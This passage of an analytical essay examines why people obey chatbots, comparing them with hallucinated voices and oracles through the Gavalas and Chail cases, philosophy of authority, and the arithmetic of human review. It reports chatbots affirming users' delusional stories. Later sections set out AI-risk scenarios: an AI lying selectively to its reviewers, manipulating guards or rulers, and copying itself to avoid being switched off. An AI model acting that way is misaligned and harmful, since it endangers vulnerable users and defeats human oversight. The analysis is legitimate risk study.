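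Gavalas and Chail each thought of his chatbot as a partner who loved him, and neither seems to have been mainly afraid of it. In this, too, they seem to resemble some patients who hear voices. Clinicians often explain obedience to voices by the power that patients see in them, but patients also obey voices they like.

### What a transcript can settle

A chatbot's words exist outside the user's mind, and the company usually keeps a copy. A judge can therefore read what the chatbot Sarai wrote, when it wrote it and what Chail had told it first. Nobody could read such a record of the demons David Berkowitz described.

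Chail had both a chatbot and voices, so his case allows a direct comparison between them. His account of the voices kept changing. In February 2022 he said that they came from outside him and that the angels really existed. That April he said he had made everything sound "bigger than it was". In March 2023 he told Blackwood that he had never truly believed in the figures and could control them. Hilliard had to infer the truth. He reasoned that if Chail had controlled Sarai, he could have summoned her whenever he liked, yet she vanished after he started medication, and the prospect of losing her had distressed him. Hilliard could quote the chatbot by date, so he did not need to make similar inferences about it.

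A full transcript could settle several of the disputes in the Gavalas case. It would show how many times Gemini mentioned a hotline, how it answered the question about role play, and whether Joel Gavalas's son or the chatbot first brought up the missions. Joel found chats on his son's computer that would fill about 2,000 printed pages. So far the public has seen only passages chosen by lawyers and reporters, which may not represent the whole log.

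Even a complete chat log can't show whether a user did what he said he did, or how seriously he took the conversation. The log records that Gavalas told Gemini he had gone to the storage facility, but confirming it would require his phone's location data or security camera footage. Someone writing a thriller with a chatbot might produce much the same text as a man who believes every line, so Google can call the exchange role play. Gemini's alleged denial that it was role play doesn't settle the matter, because a character in a story could say the same thing. If Gavalas did drive to the airport with knives, that is much better evidence of what he believed than anything he typed.

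Above all, a log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Hilliard knew exactly what Sarai had written, but could say only that Chail's plan predated the chatbot. Whether Chail would have boarded the train without Sarai's reassurance is the same kind of question as whether Laney would have killed her sons without a sign from God. Dates can rule out some causes, since a message can't have prompted a purchase made three weeks earlier, but they can't prove that an earlier message caused a later act.

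### Changing what the chatbot writes

A developer can change a chatbot's replies for all its users at once, whereas clinicians can't change what a hallucinated voice says. The developer can therefore prevent some harm without first finding the people at risk, though a bad change also reaches every user.

Having a chatbot say that it is an AI does not seem to be enough. Gemini reportedly did so several times, but the story resumed. On 18 December 2021 Chail asked the chatbot Sarai whether its love was only programming, and it truthfully answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day, when he wanted a different answer, it said that their love was real. A disclaimer might work better if the chatbot then stayed out of the story, but these two cases cannot show whether it would.

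Developers also need to know whether a change has worked. *DelusionEval* (2026) offers a way to measure chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, and argues that such tests should use long, realistic conversations like those of vulnerable users, which ordinary collections of chats do not capture. A model could pass a test made of single alarming messages and still go along with a story that grows over six weeks. In its reply to the lawsuit, Google cited an evaluation in which its newer Gemini 3 was the only model to pass every critical test on self-harm, but it is hard to know how reassuring that result is, given this limitation of testing. Joseph Miller, who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Chow that nobody is yet testing whether a model will start persuading a user of delusions unprompted, because such testing is so difficult.

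A company able to change its chatbot could also run an experiment that transcripts can't replace. It could give a more sceptical version to a random half of its users and compare how many in each half had a crisis. If one user in 5,000 has a psychotic crisis each year and the new version prevents a fifth of these crises, the company would need to follow about 1.8 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large developers have that many users, but they would also need a way to learn who became ill, because people in a crisis may stop writing to the chatbot.

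## When following a machine is reasonable, and what past obedience predicts

Following a machine is often sensible, though the people in the chatbot cases seem to have trusted one too much. If a scuba diver's wrist computer shows that she should wait at five metres before surfacing, she is wiser to wait than to guess how much nitrogen is left in her body. Philosophers who study authority have tried to explain what makes such deference reasonable.

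### Raz's test

Under Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an authority is normally justified if people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by accepting its directives as binding than by working out what to do themselves. The dive computer meets this test because the diver wants to avoid decompression sickness, and she is more likely to do so by obeying the computer than by guessing.

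*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) describes Raz's conditions for following a directive. The directive must come from an attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the person receiving it. A dive computer meets this condition indirectly, because its designers had divers' safety in mind. A shopping assistant that ranks products by how much the sellers pay does not meet it, even if its suggestions are often good. Getting the right answer must also matter more than deciding for oneself. A woman would have a reason to choose her own husband even if a program could predict better than she could which of two men would make her happy.

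In 2006 Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority passes the test, because "to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this requirement, and Placani criticises it in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. It may be the hardest requirement for AI to meet. The diver can rely on years of testing, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unusual tax problem often can't tell whether its judgment on that problem is better than hers.

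The anarchist Robert Paul Wolff rejected all authority of this kind. He thought people have a duty to judge for themselves whether each act is right, so they can never owe anyone obedience. Raz replied that following an authority can be an exercise of judgment, much like deciding to use a technical device.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that getting better results by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason to think they have authority. A man might manage his money better if he did whatever his accountant sister told him, but that gives her no right to order him about. This is a serious problem for a theory of governments and bosses, but it matters less for machines, because the diver can follow her computer without thinking it has a right to her obedience. For AI, Raz's test is best read as a guide to when following is wise, not to when it is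 a duty.

### Should an expert's judgment replace your own?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's idea to belief. In her view, an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons on a question instead of being added to them. The person still has those reasons but doesn't weigh them against the authority's judgment, just as a driver who accepts the law's authority doesn't weigh her hurry against a red light. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense.

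The replacement is justified when the person carefully judges that she will do better by believing the authority than by working out the answer herself. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) argues that careful reflection is the only test we have, since nobody can step outside her own mind to check her beliefs against the world.

The main argument for replacement is about track records. Suppose a program reads X-rays correctly 90% of the time and a doctor does so 70% of the time. Each X-ray has two possible readings, and the program and the doctor make mistakes independently. Over 100 X-rays they will disagree about 34, and the program will be right about 27 of those. If the doctor always adopts the program's reading, she will be right 90 times. If she keeps her own reading in half of the disagreements, with no skill in choosing which half, she will be right only 80 times.

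Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that a third policy could beat both of these. The doctor could follow the program except when its reading seems highly doubtful. If she overrode it ten times and was right six times, she would score 92. But to do this she has to weigh her own evidence, which Zagzebski's view does not allow.

Lackey's deeper objection is that people who replace their own reasons with an authority's word have no way to notice a bad authority. She imagines a churchgoer whose pastor, her authority on moral questions, tells her that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer knows much that counts against this, but the pastor's word is supposed to have replaced it all. Zagzebski answers that a doctor who makes an outrageous claim, such as prescribing 4,000 pills an hour, loses his authority because the patient trusts him less than she trusts her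 own belief that this is too many. Lackey points out that the patient has reached this conclusion by weighing the doctor's word against her own evidence. Members of an insular sect may never reach such a conclusion, because they learned what counts as outrageous from the sect.

Lackey's objection relies on an intuition that *Preemptive Authority* acknowledges most philosophers share, that an obviously false statement is an excellent reason to doubt an expert. She seems right that people must keep some evidence of their own. In the Gavalas case, for example, the door code that allegedly failed should have counted against the chatbot. But her objection doesn't mean that people should reconsider every question. A diver can check her dive computer's record and battery before a dive and then follow what it displays.

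Lackey would treat every expert as an adviser, like an expert witness whose testimony jurors weigh with the other evidence. She adds that people who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind. Judging chatbots this way could mislead people, because chatbots can explain things clearly and patiently whether or not they are right. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot gave a short rationale with its wrong answers.

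Lange proposes a compromise. Users should defer by default to a system with a proven record, but hold back in four situations:

- The question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably did not consider.

In 2025 he thought few systems had earned this default, though some in medical imaging came close. His last exception is the easiest to misuse, because people who overrate their own knowledge will often think they know something the system missed. Whether their overrides do more good than harm depends on how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

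### When a human check makes answers worse

Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *p*. A person reviews each answer and either accepts it or switches to the opposite one. She rejects right answers with probability *a* and wrong answers with probability *b*. Her accuracy after the review is

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Correcting errors raises accuracy by (1 − *p*)*b*, and changing right answers to wrong ones lowers it by *pa*. The review therefore improves accuracy only if *p* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*).

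In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3% of its right answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. As an illustration, the threshold at those rates is 0.202 ÷ (0.073 + 0.202), or about 73%.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy after review | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63.7% | +3.7 points |
| 80% | 78.2% | −1.8 points |
| 95% | 89.1% | −5.9 points |
| 99% | 92.0% | −7.0 points |

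The real threshold in that experiment was probably lower, because the puzzles had open-ended answers and someone who rejected a wrong answer could replace it with another wrong one. The threshold rises to about 84% with the rates from people who received payment and feedback, and falls to 46% with the rates from people who had 30 seconds per question. In the latter case, checking would reduce the accuracy of any system that was already right more than half the time. The threshold is above 50% only when selectivity (*b* − *a*) is positive.

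The more reliable an AI is, the fewer of its right answers a reviewer can reject and still improve on it. If a system is right 99% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, she improves on it only if she rejects fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers. She may also catch a smaller share of the errors as they become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss things that seldom occur, and cites an analysis in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate.

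Experiments on lie detection show the same problem. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people saw the judgments of a model that was right about 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. Even if they accepted all of its mistakes, they must have rejected at least 15% of its correct judgments. The paper also cites a meta-analysis which found that working with AI tends to help on tasks where people are better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI is better.

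### Asking people only when the machine is unsure

A reviewer could still improve a system's answers to its hardest questions. A system that is right 95% of the time on average may be right only 60% of the time on those.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this idea on fact-checking by using human ratings only when the AI's confidence fell below a cut-off. Using the majority vote of unassisted human raters in those cases made accuracy 3% higher than with the AI alone. The best cut-off was never above 75% confidence. That is close to the 73% threshold, but probably by coincidence, since the tasks were different and a model's confidence may not match its accuracy.

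It seems to matter that the raters were unassisted, because showing them everything the AI fact-checker had produced made the results worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and found that people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore favours having the person and the AI answer separately, with a tiebreaker when they disagree. In a comparison covering more than 50,000 human choices, this method did better than giving people the AI's advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin toss. According to the paper, advice falls short because people can't distinguish right advice from wrong well enough and rely on it too little overall. This low reliance seems to conflict with the high following rates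 in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but their participants had chosen to open the chatbot, often for a puzzle they couldn't solve, and people who have already given their own answer may be more reluctant to change it.

### When accuracy is the wrong measure

The threshold counts every mistake equally, so it can mislead when some mistakes are disastrous. If a reviewer with the rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment checked the system that is right 99% of the time, she would reject about 36 right answers for every error she caught. Her checking would reduce total harm only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 36 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A pharmacist checking software that classifies drug combinations as safe may be in this position, because a patient could die if she accepts a wrong result, while doubting a correct one only wastes a phone call.

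The number of errors depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps people submit three times as many applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency will approve 50% more harmful applications than before (3 × ½ = 1.5).

The calculation also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are accidents. An adviser with aims of its own could answer honestly on 99 questions out of 100 and mislead people on the one that mattered to it. It could also choose the lie that a reviewer was least likely to catch. Its average accuracy would still be 99%, and its good record would make people more likely to believe the lie.

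Human experts can do this too. In *False Authorities* (2024), Jäger describes predatory experts as people who systematically misuse their expert status as a cover for predatory behaviour. He distinguishes them from quacks, who wrongly think they are competent, and charlatans, who may know that they are not. Predatory experts are competent, so testing their competence won't expose them. They also fail Raz's condition that directives should serve the recipient's reasons. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey uses such experts as a further objection to letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons.

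An AI system can serve someone else's interests without having aims of its own. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which a platform and its sellers learn to exploit weaknesses in the AI agents that shop for consumers. The measure of harm was 37.1% when consumers always followed their agents, and still 15.1% when they ignored half the recommendations and chose the best product themselves. Real consumers would probably do worse, because the model assumes that anyone who ignores the agent finds the best product.

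### The prediction that people will do what a powerful AI wants

Some writers on AI risk think a sufficiently capable AI with harmful aims could get people to carry out its plans. Harari comes close to predicting this from past obedience in his remark about religions, discussed at the beginning. The arguments below depend on how well an AI could persuade people, so they don't require that anyone ever obeyed a dog or an oracle.

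*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI beyond human control would need people to act for it in the physical world until robots are as dexterous and common as humans. The AI could gain someone's trust before manipulating them, or offer a dictator technological or political advantages in exchange for help. People have some defences against manipulation by other people, but an AI might discover methods they have never encountered, just as Go programs found strategies the best players had not foreseen.

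According to *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a superintelligent system would probably develop unforeseen skills in manipulating people. The paper also cites Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, who argues that such skills could lead to catastrophe even if the system used them on only a few powerful people.

The same idea appears in arguments about whether people could switch off a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that humans will have several chances to notice a threat and intervene. It responds that a superintelligence could shape public opinion with highly persuasive content, and could copy itself elsewhere before anyone acted.

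Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI safety, thinks an AI could persuade even the people guarding it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites his AI-box experiment for the claim that "It would make you want to let it out." In this game, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into releasing it. He reported winning some of the games but kept the transcripts private. A few games between humans can show that someone who expects to refuse may give in, but not how often this would happen with a real AI and real consequences.

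In *Hacking humans* (2017), a commenter asked Stuart Armstrong why an AI should be more dangerous than a charismatic person. Armstrong answered that people judge methods of persuasion partly by their power. They see nothing wrong with a calm 20-minute conversation, but call it brainwashing to keep someone awake for 20 days while repeating a message. He worries that an AI could achieve the effects of brainwashing through calm conversation. If it could convince anyone of anything that way, convincing someone would be no evidence that it was right.

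Another commenter replied that being a computer does not give a system charisma, and that an AI would have to understand people's social feelings better than people do themselves. That doubt was reasonable in 2017. In the later donation experiment, talking to ChatGPT did not significantly change what people pledged, but this supports the doubt only weakly because the chatbot mostly went along with their plans.

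### Resistance, backing and payment

Clinical studies of people who hear voices support the claim that they obey selectively, depending on what the voice demands and what they believe about it. The studies don't support the broader objection to the prediction, that people resist most commands from strange sources, because many patients had carried out harmful commands and nobody has a good count of refusals.

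Selective obedience protects people less well if a plan needs only a few helpers. But each refusal puts the plan at risk, because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges, trying to persuade someone could leak part of it. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time, each with a 1% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of reporting it, and one report is enough to stop the plan. The AI has a 1 in 11 chance of finding one helper before anyone reports it, and a (1/11)³ chance, or less than 1 in 1,300, of finding three.

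These odds depend heavily on whether the request looks suspicious. If only one person in 1,000 would report it, the chance of finding three helpers before anyone does rises to about 75%. Public resistance would be much less likely to stop an AI that could divide a plan into harmless-looking errands. The same is true if people report the requests but nobody takes the reports seriously.

Strange sources have usually needed human backing to be obeyed. King Sarhili backed Nongqawuse, and more people obeyed an apparent volunteer in Milgram's laboratory when the experimenter had put him in charge. So people would probably obey an AI acting alone less than one that an employer or an army had put in charge. That employer or army could also undermine the AI's authority by openly contradicting it, as two of Milgram's experimenters undermined each other's by disagreeing.

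This reply is less reassuring if institutions routinely give AI systems authority. A worker might then carry out a harmful instruction because it came through the usual software, without asking whether a person had approved it. The dictator example raises a similar problem. If an AI persuaded one ruler, thousands of officials could carry out its plan while obeying an ordinary human superior, and research on whether people obey robots would hardly apply to them.

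Payment or usefulness may also influence people more than authority does. A courier who accepts £50 to move a box doesn't need to trust the customer's judgment or recognise its right to command. The dictator in the example is also making a trade, because he gets something he wants. In the earthquake-relief experiment, whether a donation counted in people's evaluations mattered more than whether their manager was human. The experiment didn't directly compare payment with authority, but it suggests that anyone predicting what people would do for an AI should consider what it can offer or withhold, as well as how much they respect it.

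If AIs get people to follow directions mainly by paying them, public scepticism about AI would be a weak defence. A courier may distrust AI and still take the job, especially if he doesn't know who the customer is. Limiting an AI's access to money and accounts, or requiring a named person to approve its orders, would address this risk more directly than teaching people to question what chatbots write.

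### How AI differs from voices and oracles

A chatbot can respond to questions about its advice. When the Delphic oracle mentioned a wooden wall, the Athenians had to debate what it meant, which gave people a chance to object. A chatbot can clear up the ambiguity and answer each objection in private, so a user may never hear what other people think. But the user can also ask for its evidence or the best case against its advice, which nobody could get from an oracle that works by poisoning a fowl. Whether a chatbot replaces discussion with other people or helps the user test its advice depends partly on the user and partly on how the developer has trained it.

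AI is also often right. The Zande poison oracle was no better than a coin toss if the operator didn't control the dose, so it failed Raz's test however sincerely people believed in it. Some AI systems pass the test on some questions, and people who follow them on those questions are responding to real evidence. Their obedience doesn't show the same weakness as obedience to an oracle, even if people follow both equally often. But a harmful direction from such a system is harder to recognise, because the system has earned trust on other questions.

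Finally, one AI system can speak to millions of people at once. A prophet's message spread through relatives, chiefs and rumours, and people along the way could change it or refuse to pass it on. If a chatbot gives 100 million people the same dangerous advice and only one in 100,000 acts on it, 1,000 people will act on it, perhaps on the same day. Their mistakes would not cancel out the way the mistakes of 1,000 separate advisers might. But researchers can check for such advice before the system's release by asking it the same question thousands of times.
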